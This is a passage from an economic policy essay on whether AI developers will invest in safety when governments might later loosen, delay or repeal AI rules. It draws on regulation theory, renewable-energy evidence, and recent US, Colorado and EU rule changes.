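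Callander's chapter is a short argument without a formal model or data on AI, and it is mainly about whether governments can act against harms they discover late. It has mixed implications for a government that has already passed a strict rule. A rule adopted early doesn't have to overcome a powerful industry's resistance to pass, but it will still face pressure from that industry later. Announcing a rule two years ahead so that developers can prepare also gives them time to grow before it takes effect.

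Barnett similarly expects AI companies to gain political power and lobby against restraint. He thinks their influence is reversible, but that it worsens society's dependence on AI, which is hard to reverse. As hospitals, armies and ordinary businesses come to rely on AI, the immediate harms of restricting it become more visible. Investors in data centres have also bet on continued progress, so they will lose money if a government holds it back. Barnett suggests that a rule will meet less opposition if it restricts the training of new models but leaves people free to use existing ones. In the example, such a rule keeps $D$ low for the voters who would notice it most.

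Not everyone who asks for looser rules will be persuasive. In Callander and Li's model, a regulator relies on companies' advice to decide whether to approve a new technology. New entrants earn nothing without approval, so they recommend it whenever they would profit, regardless of the harm, and the regulator learns little from them. The established company is more believable because it already profits from the status quo, but it recommends approval only if it expects to win the new market too, which becomes less likely the more competitors it has. When there are very many firms, a regulator whose main aim is to avoid harm almost never approves the technology.

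If a strict AI rule is already in place, many developers asking for a looser one might achieve surprisingly little. But the companies in this model can only make claims that the regulator cannot check. They cannot contribute to campaigns or threaten to move jobs, the kinds of power that matter most in Callander's chapter.

### Companies that want to keep a strict rule

Developers that have already complied may want the government to keep the rule. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, explain why using a company that can operate in either of two industries, one of which the government supports with a subsidy or a favourable regulation. Moving between the industries costs $s$. Once the company has moved to the supported industry, the policy is worth $2s$ more to it than before, because it no longer has to pay $s$ to benefit from the policy and would have to pay $s$ to move back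 if the policy ended. So it will spend more on lobbying to keep the policy than it would have spent to obtain it.

The developer with the 100-million-dollar safety project is in a similar position. Before it invests, the rule is worth 150 million dollars to it, which is the 250 million in extra income minus the cost of the project. After it invests, losing the rule would reduce that income from 250 million to 50 million, so the rule is worth 200 million. The 50 million difference is the spending it could not recover without the rule. Because the developer would lose this money if the government broke its promise, it has more reason to fight for the rule after investing.

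Coate and Morris predict that policies will last longer when companies have sunk more money in response to them. The usual fear is nearly the opposite, that sunk investment tempts governments to change the rules. Both effects can operate at once, because investment can make officials want to change a rule while increasing the pressure on them to keep it. In Coate and Morris's model, an official cares about society's total wealth but also accepts political contributions. The company's earlier investment changes the outcome only for officials in a middle range, since very public-spirited officials reject the policy regardless of the investment and very self-interested ones always sell it for contributions.

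Whether a government has reason to loosen a rule depends heavily on who else is lobbying. Coate and Morris assume that the company is the only lobbyist, and they admit that their theory relies critically on this. With an AI rule, developers that had not prepared would lobby on the other side, along with customers who want new models sooner. The type of safety spending matters too. For the developer that spends only 50 million dollars on building and would pay another 150 million for monitoring and staff, the rule is worth just 100 million after the building work, because losing the rule would also end the recurring bills. Recurring costs therefore give the developer less reason to defend the rule.

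Companies have supported strict rules in other industries. Puller describes how Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger energy standards to gain an advantage over less innovative rivals. Chrysler favoured a higher American fuel-economy standard in the 1980s, after dropping many of its large cars, while General Motors and Ford generally opposed it. DuPont, a leading developer of alternatives to ozone-destroying chemicals, planned to stop making those chemicals ahead of schedule, and some analysts believed it hoped to speed up regulation and hurt rivals without alternatives. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) also reports that companies can obtain stricter American health and safety standards on their own products by choosing which scientific information to provide.

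These companies mostly wanted new or tougher standards, which are harder to ask for than keeping a rule already in force. So a prepared AI developer could plausibly defend an existing test. I expect this mainly where compliance is uneven. If every large developer has complied, the rule no longer gives any of them an advantage over the others, although it may still keep out smaller newcomers.

A rule that survives for this reason may also stop protecting the public. Callander warns that the first companies in a market may use their political power to obtain standards that favour their technical approach. Callander and Li give the example of RCA, the dominant American radio company, which argued in the 1930s that FM radio would interfere with AM broadcasts and the new medium of television. The Federal Communications Commission cited these fears, which nobody could test, when it restricted FM.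 The restrictions delayed FM for well over a decade, and RCA was able to profit from it when it arrived. An AI developer could likewise defend the parts of a safety rule that burden its rivals and ask the government to drop the parts that burden it.

### The opposite temptation

Investment can also give a government reason to tighten a rule. Suppose developers have paid for secure networks and faster tests, so under the strict test the public loses 2 billion dollars to harm and 1 billion to delay. An even stricter test would halve the harm to 1 billion and raise the cost of delay to 1.5 billion, reducing the total from 3 billion to 2.5 billion. The government then has a good reason to adopt the stricter test, but developers must pay to meet it.

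Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, describe the ratchet effect as the tendency for someone who performs well today to face more demanding terms tomorrow. For example, factory workers paid by the piece have long feared that working too fast would lead managers to cut the rate.

Laffont and Tirole's model has a regulator and a company that carries out one project in each of two periods. The company knows how efficient it is, but the regulator sees only the final cost, which depends on the company's efficiency and on its effort. After the first project, the regulator uses what it has learned to set new terms. The company's reasoning runs as follows:

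1. If it reveals exactly how efficient it is, the regulator will set terms for the second project that leave it no profit beyond the minimum it needs to take part.
2. It can instead pretend to be slightly less efficient by working less hard and reporting a slightly higher cost. This loses it very little on the first project, because a small move away from the best choice hardly affects profit.
3. On the second project, it keeps a profit roughly equal to the amount by which it understated its efficiency.

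If the company understates its efficiency by 0.01, it loses on the order of 0.0001 and later gains close to 0.01. Because understating is profitable, no first-period terms can lead companies at every level of efficiency to reveal that level fully. Laffont and Tirole show that the problem disappears if the regulator can commit to offering the same terms twice and ignoring what it learns. They assume that it cannot, mainly because one administration cannot bind the next.

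AI developers differ from this company because governments do not usually pay them to carry out projects. But a developer that passes a safety test cheaply shows the regulator that compliance costs it little, which might encourage the regulator to set a harder test. The developer may therefore have a reason to make safety look more expensive than it is. A government deciding whether to loosen the rule would then overestimate the cost of keeping it.

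Puller applies the ratchet effect to environmental rules. In his model, a regulator announces a standard, companies spend money on ways to meet it more cheaply, and the regulator then revises the standard before the companies compete for customers. With only one company, the regulator's inability to commit leaves society worse off, because the company holds back on innovation to avoid a tougher standard. With several, a company that can comply cheaply may welcome a tougher standard because it raises its rivals' costs. This motive can offset the ratchet effect, and a regulator that cannot commit may even get more clean technology than one that can.

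Uncertainty about future rules can have a similar effect. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* finds that a government may do best to threaten a stricter rule that it will impose only with some probability. The threat is credible because the government has no reason to abandon this policy later.

Frontier AI has several large competitors, so Puller's results for competing companies are probably more relevant. They depend on how evenly the companies have prepared. If one is far ahead, a regulator may hesitate to tighten the rule because doing so could drive the others out of the market. For example, when the US Department of Energy set refrigerator standards in 1998, it feared that requiring every manufacturer to match the most efficient one would raise antitrust concerns.

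## Does the fear of looser rules reduce safety spending beforehand?

When a government may have reason to loosen a rule later, a developer can protect itself by not spending on safety beforehand. The original example included only the extra income from safety work, but a fuller calculation also includes what the developer would earn if it skipped the work.

Suppose it would earn 5 without the work, in hundreds of millions of dollars. The work costs 3. If the government keeps the rule, rivals that did not prepare cannot release their new models, and the developer earns 10. If the government loosens the rule, the developer earns only 4, because the work delayed its model and some customers went to faster rivals. With $p$ again the probability that the government keeps the rule, investing pays if

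$$10p + 4(1-p) - 3 > 5,$$

that is, if $p$ is above $(5+3-4)/(10-4)$, or about 67 percent. More generally, let $N$ be the developer's income without the work and $C$ the cost of the work. Let $K$ be the income of a developer that did the work if the government keeps the rule, and $L$ its income if the government loosens it. The required belief is then

$$p^* = \frac{N + C - L}{K - L}.$$

The numerator is what the developer loses by having invested if the government loosens the rule. In the example, the developer has 1 left after paying for the work, 4 less than if it had done nothing. The denominator is how much the government's decision changes the payoff of a developer that has invested. When $N$ is zero, the formula gives 25 percent, as in the original example.

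If $L$ is at least $N + C$, which is 8 here, the developer invests in safety whether or not it trusts the government. If $K$ is below 8, it doesn't invest even if it trusts the government completely, because the rule isn't worth enough to it. The government's credibility therefore matters only when $L$ is below 8 and $K$ is at least 8.

| Change to the example | Required belief |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
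| The work costs 2 instead of 3 | 50% |
| The work costs 4 instead of 3 | 83% |
| Several rivals also prepare, so the developer earns 9 instead of 10 under the rule | 80% |
| Customers pay 2 more for a safer model, whatever the government does | 33% |
| A developer that did not prepare earns 2 instead of 5 if the government keeps the rule | 44% |

The basic formula assumes that an unprepared developer earns the same income whether or not the government keeps the rule. The last row corrects this, because a strict rule might leave that developer with only old models to sell. The more a developer would lose by being unprepared, the less it needs to trust the government before it starts safety work.

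### The value of waiting

Up to now the developer has had to decide once and for all. In practice it may be able to wait for an election or a court ruling, and start once it knows what will happen to the rule. Suppose that a late start reduces its income under the rule by $d$, because its model comes out later. Starting now is better than waiting if

$$10p + 4(1-p) - 3 > (10-d-3)p + 5(1-p),$$

that is, if $p$ is above $4/(4+d)$. If a late start costs the developer 1, the required belief rises from 67 to 80 percent, and if it costs only 0.5, to 89 percent. A late start that costs 2 or more is no better than not starting at all, so the figure stays at 67 percent.

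A developer that gives the rule a 75 percent chance would therefore do the work if it had to choose today, but would wait if it could catch up later at a cost of 1. It may still comply eventually, but the public gets the protection later, and until then the government has few prepared companies to point to when somebody proposes dropping the rule. A government that often extends its deadlines makes this worse because it lowers $d$, and companies then expect an extension if enough of them are late.

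Rodrik made a similar argument about economic reforms in heavily indebted developing countries. The reforms needed investment to succeed, but investors had good reason to hold back until they knew whether a reform would succeed. He concluded that even moderate uncertainty about policy can act as a "hefty tax on investment", and that a sensible reform may do damage if it makes people doubt that it will last.

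Doubt can speed up investment instead of delaying it. In *Green capacity investment under subsidy withdrawal risk*, a theoretical model of subsidies that a government may withdraw, a higher risk of withdrawal makes a company invest sooner but on a smaller scale. The difference is probably that the company can collect a subsidy already on offer, while a safety rule that starts in two years gives a prepared developer no advantage until then. Once the rule is in force, a developer that doubts it will last might also hurry, and do just enough work for its next model to pass the test.

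### Holding out together

The developer's belief also depends on what other developers do. Enforcing a strict test does more harm if hardly any of them can pass it, since the public then gets few new models. Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, study this problem in environmental rules that work only if companies make irreversible investments to reduce the cost of compliance. A company may deliberately not invest, forcing the regulator to void the rule. This reverses the usual hold-up problem, because the companies exploit the government's reluctance to enforce a rule that nobody can meet.

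An invented example with four large developers shows how this could happen. The government will enforce the test only if at least three of them have prepared. Preparing costs 3, as before, and the four cases are as follows.

| What the developers do | What the government does | What a developer earns after costs |
|---|---|---|
| None prepares | Drops the test | 5 each |
| One prepares alone | Drops the test | 1 for the one that prepared |
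| All four prepare | Keeps the test | 4 each |
| One refuses while three prepare | Keeps the test | 2 for the one that refused |

If each developer expects the others to prepare, it will prepare too, because that gets it 4 rather than 2, and if each expects the others not to prepare, it won't either, because that gets it 5 rather than 1. Either expectation therefore turns out to be correct. The developers prefer the outcome in which nobody prepares, and they can reach it without a secret agreement if each doubts that the others intend to prepare, or hears them complain in public that the test is impossible to pass.

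If the government would enforce the test only if all four developers had prepared, any one of them could defeat it by refusing to prepare. That developer would earn 5 instead of 4, and the other three would be left with 1 each. So a government that says it will wait until the whole industry is ready gives each large developer a veto.

Gersbach and Glazer find that an emissions tax alone may not solve this problem, but that tradable permits can. Under a permit system, a company may pollute only as much as its permits allow, and it can buy permits from other companies or sell its own. This probably helps because permits are worth most when few companies have invested in cutting emissions. A company that invests while the others hold out can sell permits to rivals that badly need them, so each company has a reason to invest even if the others don't. With a tax, the government can set a low rate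 if it finds that few companies have invested, and those that did invest gain very little.

In Gersbach and Glazer's solution, every company invests and the government, acting in its own interest at the time, goes ahead with the rule. This can happen even if the companies trade no permits and the market price is low. The lack of trading may mean that they have cut pollution a great deal.

Karp (2008) reaches a compatible conclusion about greenhouse gases by comparing permits with direct requirements on each company. When companies expect direct requirements, they imitate one another's investment decisions, and more than one outcome is possible. This creates uncertainty about the rule even if nobody doubts the government's intentions. Permits remove that uncertainty, but in Karp's model they also lead companies to invest differently from one another and to gain a good deal from trading. The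 amount of trading is therefore a poor measure of whether a permit system works.

Permits would be harder to use for AI safety. A tonne of sulphur does much the same harm whichever power plant in a region emits it, so it matters little who holds the permit. A permit to release an untested model would be dangerous because a careful developer could sell it to a careless one. Permits for the computing power used in training would be easier to count, but they would limit the scale of training without rewarding developers for testing their models well.

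AI developers may also find it harder to hold out together than power companies do. If one developer has a model that passes the test and enough computing power to serve many more customers, the government can enforce the test without depriving the public of much. That developer would then gain its rivals' customers, which gives each developer a strong incentive to prepare first. The incentive is weaker if computing power is scarce or customers cannot easily switch.

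### Customers and accidents

Developers have some reasons to spend on safety even if they expect the government to break its promise. In the formula, these reasons raise $L$, the income from safety work under a loosened rule. The most obvious is that customers dislike accidents. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines this incentive in a supply chain where one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty, and would rather have paid for a safer model.

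The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits all the firms.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Safety training reduces accidents, but each additional unit helps less than the one before. Suppose a firm's accident losses are $9/s$, where $s$ is the total amount of safety training in its product, and each unit of training costs 1. The firm minimises $9/s + s$ by choosing $s = 3$. If the provider has already supplied the equivalent of 1 unit, the firm adds 2, and if the provider has supplied 3 or more, the firm adds nothing. Quadrupling accident losses, for instance through larger fines, only doubles the total training the firm wants, from 3 to 6.

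Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A firm with fewer accidents than its competitors has lower costs and takes business from them, so part of its gain is their loss. But the provider may invest too little, because it earns money from a safer model only through higher fees, and the firms keep part of the benefit when they bargain over those fees. The firms would together be willing to pay for a safer model, but they do not because each bargains separately.

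This matters because a frontier developer is usually the provider in such a chain. Its incentive to invest in safety grows with the number of firms it serves, since one round of safety training helps them all. The incentive is also stronger if firms pay a fixed subscription rather than by the amount of text the model processes. Tsoy assumes that only the firms pay for accidents, but reports that making the provider liable leads to a similar result.

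The conditions are fairly narrow, since Tsoy considers ordinary accidents, such as offensive or unqualified answers, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Customers can only reward safety they can observe, and they have little reason to pay to protect strangers. Fines could provide some of the missing incentive, but they are also government rules, so a developer may doubt them for the same reasons it doubts a safety test.

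### Restraint among rivals

Developers might also hold back because a catastrophe would ruin them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would do this without a government making them.

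In their model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to improve its AI, from a complete pause to top speed. Safety research advances by itself at a steady rate, slower than top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company is level with safety research or behind it. Once that company moves ahead, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The companies are "pacing" if they advance only as fast as safety research, and "racing" if they go at top speed.

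Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own progress, and $\beta$ the rate at which its profit shrinks with its rival's progress. Let $g$ be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Finally, let $h$ be the risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a single constant rate. Pacing and racing can both sustain themselves if

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \le h \le (1-g)\alpha.$$

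The lower limit on the risk is the extra profit growth the companies get by racing together instead of pacing together. Below it, both are better off racing, so pacing cannot last. The upper limit is the profit growth a company gives up by slowing down alone while its rival races. Above it, a company would rather slow down for a while even if its rival is racing, so a race cannot last. Between the two limits, each company does what it expects the other to do.

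In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh use $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. They choose the danger so that $h$ is 0.9 and let one company start slightly ahead. If the rival always races, the leader gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races, even though both companies would prefer to pace together. If safety research moved at 90 percent of top speed instead, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same danger would be more than enough to rule out a permanent race.

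Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient companies all make pacing easier. But pacing fails if AI has already moved too far ahead of safety research. The leader would then have to wait so long for safety to catch up, and face so much danger in the meantime, that it prefers to keep racing.

Secrecy is another obstacle because AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and a rival may notice a sudden acceleration only when the new model comes out. The longer that takes, the larger the lead a cheating company can build before its rival responds. When the danger is between the two limits and never rises above the upper one, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with the same values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $g$, a constant danger and a discount rate of 3, increasing the danger from 0.75 to 0.9 more than doubles the longest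 delay that pacing can survive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

A developer that expects its rivals to slow down has less need of a government rule, because it can slow down too without losing customers. But in the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed and nobody pays for it, so the companies choose only how long to wait. The result therefore applies to pauses, and we can learn little from it about whether a developer would build better tests or secure its networks. The model also includes only two companies. With more, each would have more rivals to watch, and more that might start a race.

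Customers punish companies for small accidents, and fear for their own survival may restrain companies when a catastrophe threatens. Neither incentive does much to prevent harm that falls mainly on outsiders and that the developer would survive, such as criminals using its model to attack hospitals. Government rules can add the most in these cases, but a developer that doubts the rules will last also has the least reason to invest in preventing such harm.

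### When developers want a rule

The developers' need for one another's cooperation can also make them welcome regulation. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a company that creates a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for one use. First the company and then the specialist adds to the model's safety, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they split the revenue equally.

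Without regulation, the model's creator and the specialist each add 0.25 to safety, which reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875. If each added 0.5, safety would reach 1 and each would earn 0.25. But a verbal agreement to do this would fail, because once the creator has added its 0.5, the specialist earns more by adding only 0.25. The specialist then earns 0.3125 and the creator earns 0.125. The creator anticipates this and does not invest the extra amount.

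A rule can solve the problem by requiring the creator to reach 0.5 and the specialist to bring the total to 1. Laufer and colleagues describe such regulation as a commitment device because it makes each company keep its side of the agreement. They prove that some rule of this type benefits both companies whenever each gets a share of the revenue. Both would even be willing to pay for such a rule, which may help explain why some companies publicly call for regulation.

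In this model, however, the regulator announces the rule before anyone invests and then always enforces it. The companies can use the rule to commit themselves only if the government can commit to enforcing it. Suppose the government enforces the first requirement but may drop the second once the creator has invested. The creator earns 0.25 if the government keeps its word and 0.125 if it does not. It would earn 0.1875 without any rule, so it gains from the announcement only if $p$, the probability that the government keeps its word, is above 50 percent. The specialist earns more if the government breaks its word, so it has a reason to lobby for that.

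The same model shows how a partial loosening could leave the public worse off than no rule. Suppose the government requires only the specialist to meet a standard, and sets it at 0.49, just below the level the companies would reach without a rule. The creator can then contribute nothing to safety, because it knows the specialist will have to supply all of it. The creator's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the specialist barely breaks even and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. This is the backfiring effect that the paper's title refers to. A government could produce it by accident if it narrowed a rule until only a weak duty on specialists remained.

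In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the firms never reduces the provider's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier result to that model's simple cost function and lack of competition between specialists. A very strict standard may instead lead firms not to use the provider's model, or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, so neither analysis covers how companies behave when they doubt the government. Evidence on that has to come from other industries.

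### Evidence from the power industry

American states have provided something close to an experiment. Many of them adopted renewable portfolio standards, which require electricity companies to get a certain share of their power from sources such as wind and sun. These standards raise the value of new wind and solar plants, which are expensive, hard to move, and worth much less if the state repeals its standard. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, found that companies invested less in new plants in states that had earlier passed and then repealed a different reform of the electricity industry.

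That earlier reform was the restructuring of electricity markets. According to Fabrizio's *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), a pre-publication presentation of the research, 24 states passed restructuring laws between 1996 and 2001, and eight repealed them between 2001 and 2007. Fabrizio used a repeal as a sign that companies might not trust the state to keep its renewable standard either. The data cover 49 states from 1990 to 2010. The table gives the average capacity of new renewable plants per state and year, in megawatts, for states that adopted a standard.

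| | Before the standard | After the standard | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| States without a repeal | 28 | 204 | 176 |
| States with a repeal | 45 | 108 | 63 |

The increase was almost three times as large in the states without a repeal. These are simple averages, and the two groups of states may differ in other ways. Fabrizio therefore also compared changes within states over time, controlling for electricity prices, population, economic output, growth in electricity sales, political support for renewable energy and the plants already in place. The response to the standard was still significantly weaker in the states with a repeal. Fabrizio told a student newspaper that the effects were "even more stark" than expected and that the standards had no significant impact in those states (The Daily Free Press' *BU prof. finds hidden costs in clean resources*).

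Another comparison helps separate distrust of the state from weak demand. Fabrizio calculated how much more renewable power each state's own standard required, and did the same for standards elsewhere in the region. In states without a repeal, companies built more when the state's own standard left a large gap to fill. In states with a repeal, this response was only about an eighth as strong. But the response to the regional gap did not differ significantly between the two groups. If the states with a repeal had simply been bad places to build, the response to regional demand should have been weaker there too.

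The evidence is limited. Only eight states had repealed a restructuring law, and a repeal may reflect something else about a state's politics that discourages investors. Fabrizio checked for this by predicting repeals from features of state government, such as whether voters elect the utility commissioners, and got consistent results. Fabrizio also lists the small sample as a limitation and asks whether findings from the electricity industry apply elsewhere.

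For AI, the most useful part of the finding may be that reversing one policy seems to have damaged trust in another. If a government drops one AI rule, companies could do less work to prepare for the next, even if the two rules have little in common. The effect is probably not the same size for AI, because a wind farm needs nearly all its money at the start, while developers pay for much of their safety work as they go. Power companies could also respond to an unreliable state by building in another, so part of the difference may come from plants that moved. A frontier developer is less able to avoid a large country's rules by moving, because it has to follow them wherever it does its safety work if it wants to sell there.

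### Payments cut after the plants were built

Fabrizio measured the fear that a government might change its policy. In Europe, several governments did change the terms for plants that companies had already built. *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments* (2021) uses data from 2000 to 2017 to compare countries that made such changes with countries that did not. A retroactive cut reduced the rate of later investment by about 45 percent for solar power and 16 percent for onshore wind. The study concludes that mistrust is likely to last once it has taken hold.

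Spain is a prominent example but is hard to interpret. Reiner compares it with Italy from 2005 to 2012. In both countries, generous subsidies, falling costs and the expectation of higher carbon prices led to large investments in wind and solar power. After the global financial crisis, both governments ran very large deficits and cut their support, though this took several years. By then they owed much more, because solar panels had quickly become cheaper while the subsidies stayed high. Italy still seemed likely to meet its 2020 renewable energy target, and Spain did not.

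Investment in Spain could have fallen after the cuts for several reasons. Investors had learned that the government might change the terms again, but the subsidies for new plants were also lower, and a country in a deep recession needs less new power. Comparing countries over the same years removes the influences they shared, such as the falling price of panels. It does not fully remove the effect of the financial crisis, which was worse in the countries that cut subsidies, so some of the 45 percent may reflect the crisis.

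The European cuts also differ from a loosened AI rule because those governments owed the money themselves and saved it by breaking their promises. A government that keeps an AI safety test pays developers nothing, so a budget crisis gives it less reason to drop the test. In both cases, however, investors lose income they had counted on. The larger effect on solar power may mean that cuts do more damage where an investment depends more on government support. If so, broken promises should reduce a developer's preparation for one particular test more than its work on network security, which it would want anyway.

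Car manufacturers' losses can have the same mixture of causes when emission rules change. Suppose a company builds a factory for electric cars, the government relaxes its limits on exhaust fumes, and the company then announces that the factory is worth billions less than it cost. The announcement is good evidence that the investment was hard to recover, but part of the loss may come from buyers who did not want the cars at that price. Separating weak demand from the effect of the rule change would require knowing what the company expected to sell under the old rule, or comparing its sales with those in a country that kept its rule. Even a loss caused entirely by the rule change would only show what happened to a company that had trusted the government. A study of later investment, like the European one, is needed to show whether companies became more cautious afterwards.

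The same distinction applies to AI developers. If a government loosens a safety test and a developer complains that its preparations were wasted, the complaint is evidence of a loss. To show that developers spent less beforehand, researchers would need data on safety budgets and staff numbers, ideally for developers that expected to face the same test but had different reasons to trust the government.

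## Have governments loosened AI rules that companies had prepared for?

Nobody seems to have collected such data for AI yet. But governments have dropped, delayed or rewritten quite a few AI rules since January 2025, and the same four questions apply to each: what the government promised, what companies had already spent, what changed, and why. If a government loosened a rule because companies had invested, the companies must have spent a good deal by then. The officials who broke the promise should also normally be the ones who made it, and they should have had some reason to think the spending had already made the public safer.

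Rules on frontier models apply to the most capable systems, whatever people use them for, and mostly concern disasters. Rules on everyday uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, mostly concern fairness.

| Rule | Applies to | Original plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Mainly frontier models | Developers share safety test results with the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
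| US reporting rule, proposed in 2024 | Frontier models | Developers report their experiments to the government | The government withdrew it in December 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier models | Start in March 2026 | Amended, with a start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | General-purpose models | Start in August 2026 | Started in August 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act | Everyday uses | Start on 1 February 2026 | A lighter law replaces it from 1 January 2027 |
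| EU duties for high-risk systems | Everyday uses | Start on 2 August 2026 for many systems | Start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Apart from the 2023 order, every rule that a government loosened had yet to take effect. Companies had had time to prepare for these rules, but none appears to have published what it spent doing so.

### A new president

President Joe Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and otherwise relied heavily on voluntary commitments. Donald Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, a report by the news agency AFP in Gulf News. In September 2024, Biden's officials had proposed a related rule requiring AI companies to report their experiments to federal regulators. The proposal stayed on the official agenda until the Trump administration withdrew it in December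 2025, according to The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*.

Developers probably lost little through either decision. They had their own reasons to test their models, and companies have little reason to prepare for a rule that is still only a proposal. A developer planning in the summer of 2024 could also see that a new administration might drop the policy after the November election. This is the risk in Stokey's model of alternating governments, since one group of officials made the promise and another broke it.

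Lobbying is harder to separate from the change of government, because the industry helped bring that change about. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), the industry donated heavily to elect Trump on the promise that he would leave AI alone. The New Republic lists about $41 million in gifts from AI executives, investors and a company led by OpenAI's chief executive. All but $5 million came after Trump had revoked the order, so the later gifts cannot explain the revocation, but they may have made the administration less likely to revive the reporting rule.

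### Colorado's law that never started

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States. It required companies that make or use "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the systems' effects and run risk management programmes. Companies had until 1 February 2026 to prepare. The promise was weak from the start, because Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed the law and immediately asked the legislature to revise it, according to an April 2026 overview on the legal commentary website Mondaq.

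Colorado legislators could not agree on how to change the state's AI law, so in August 2025 they only delayed its start to 30 June 2026, through the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025). Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* explains that the delay was meant to give them time for larger changes the following year. Companies therefore had reason to think that the rule they were preparing for might not last.

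On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law, or any amended version of it. The order would last until the attorney general had written detailed rules and the court had ruled in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement bill, which passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect.

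The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mostly requires disclosure. From 1 January 2027, developers must tell the businesses that use their systems about the systems' purpose, the kinds of data they were trained on and their known limitations. Those businesses must tell people when a system will influence an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the system's part in it. The person can then ask for a human to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay even this start date.

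A company that had prepared for the old law can probably still use some of its work. A list of its AI systems and their weaknesses will help it meet the new duties, but an impact assessment in the old format no longer has a legal purpose. The state government's technology office had also catalogued its own AI systems, evaluated their risks and taken steps to comply with the 2024 law. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), a note by the legislature's analysts on the bill's costs, assumes that the money already budgeted for the old law will cover the new requirements.

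Colorado is a closer example than Washington of a government breaking its own promise, because one governor, Jared Polis, signed the law, its delay and its replacement. Manny Rutinel, whom NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes as an architect of the state's AI law, also sponsored the replacement. But Polis had disliked the law since before anybody spent money on it. He had also supported an attempt in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Companies' investment therefore does not seem to have changed his preferences.

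Cost and outside pressure explain more. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis feared high costs for businesses and for state and local governments. Holland & Knight (2026) attribute the rewrite to months of legal and political pressure, including federal opposition. According to the budget note, the state's analysts assumed in 2024 that the law would not apply to any of the state's existing computer systems, most of which followed fixed instructions. Software makers then built generative AI into many ordinary products, which legislators could not easily have foreseen, and this left the state with systems to check.

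Companies that had spent heavily on compliance might have defended the old law, as Coate and Morris's model predicts. The lopsided votes suggest that few did so effectively. Perhaps few had spent much, or the law gave prepared companies no advantage worth defending.

### Europe's late postponement

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and gave companies two years to prepare for many of its duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties. The European Union adopted the postponement in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August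 2028.

The EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls this "the very last minute", but companies had been expecting a delay. In March, the Council, which represents the member states, had agreed its position, and the European Parliament had backed a delay by 569 votes to 45 (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*). A company that stopped preparing in April took some legal risk but correctly predicted the delay.

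A delay costs a prepared company much less than a repeal. Suppose a bank spent 10 million euros on work it would not have done without the rule, and could have earned 8 percent a year on that money elsewhere. A 16-month delay costs it about 1.1 million euros in lost returns, plus the cost of keeping the work up to date. If the EU had repealed the duties, the bank would have lost nearly all of the 10 million. The bank also loses any advantage it expected over unprepared competitors during those 16 months, and that loss could be larger than either figure.

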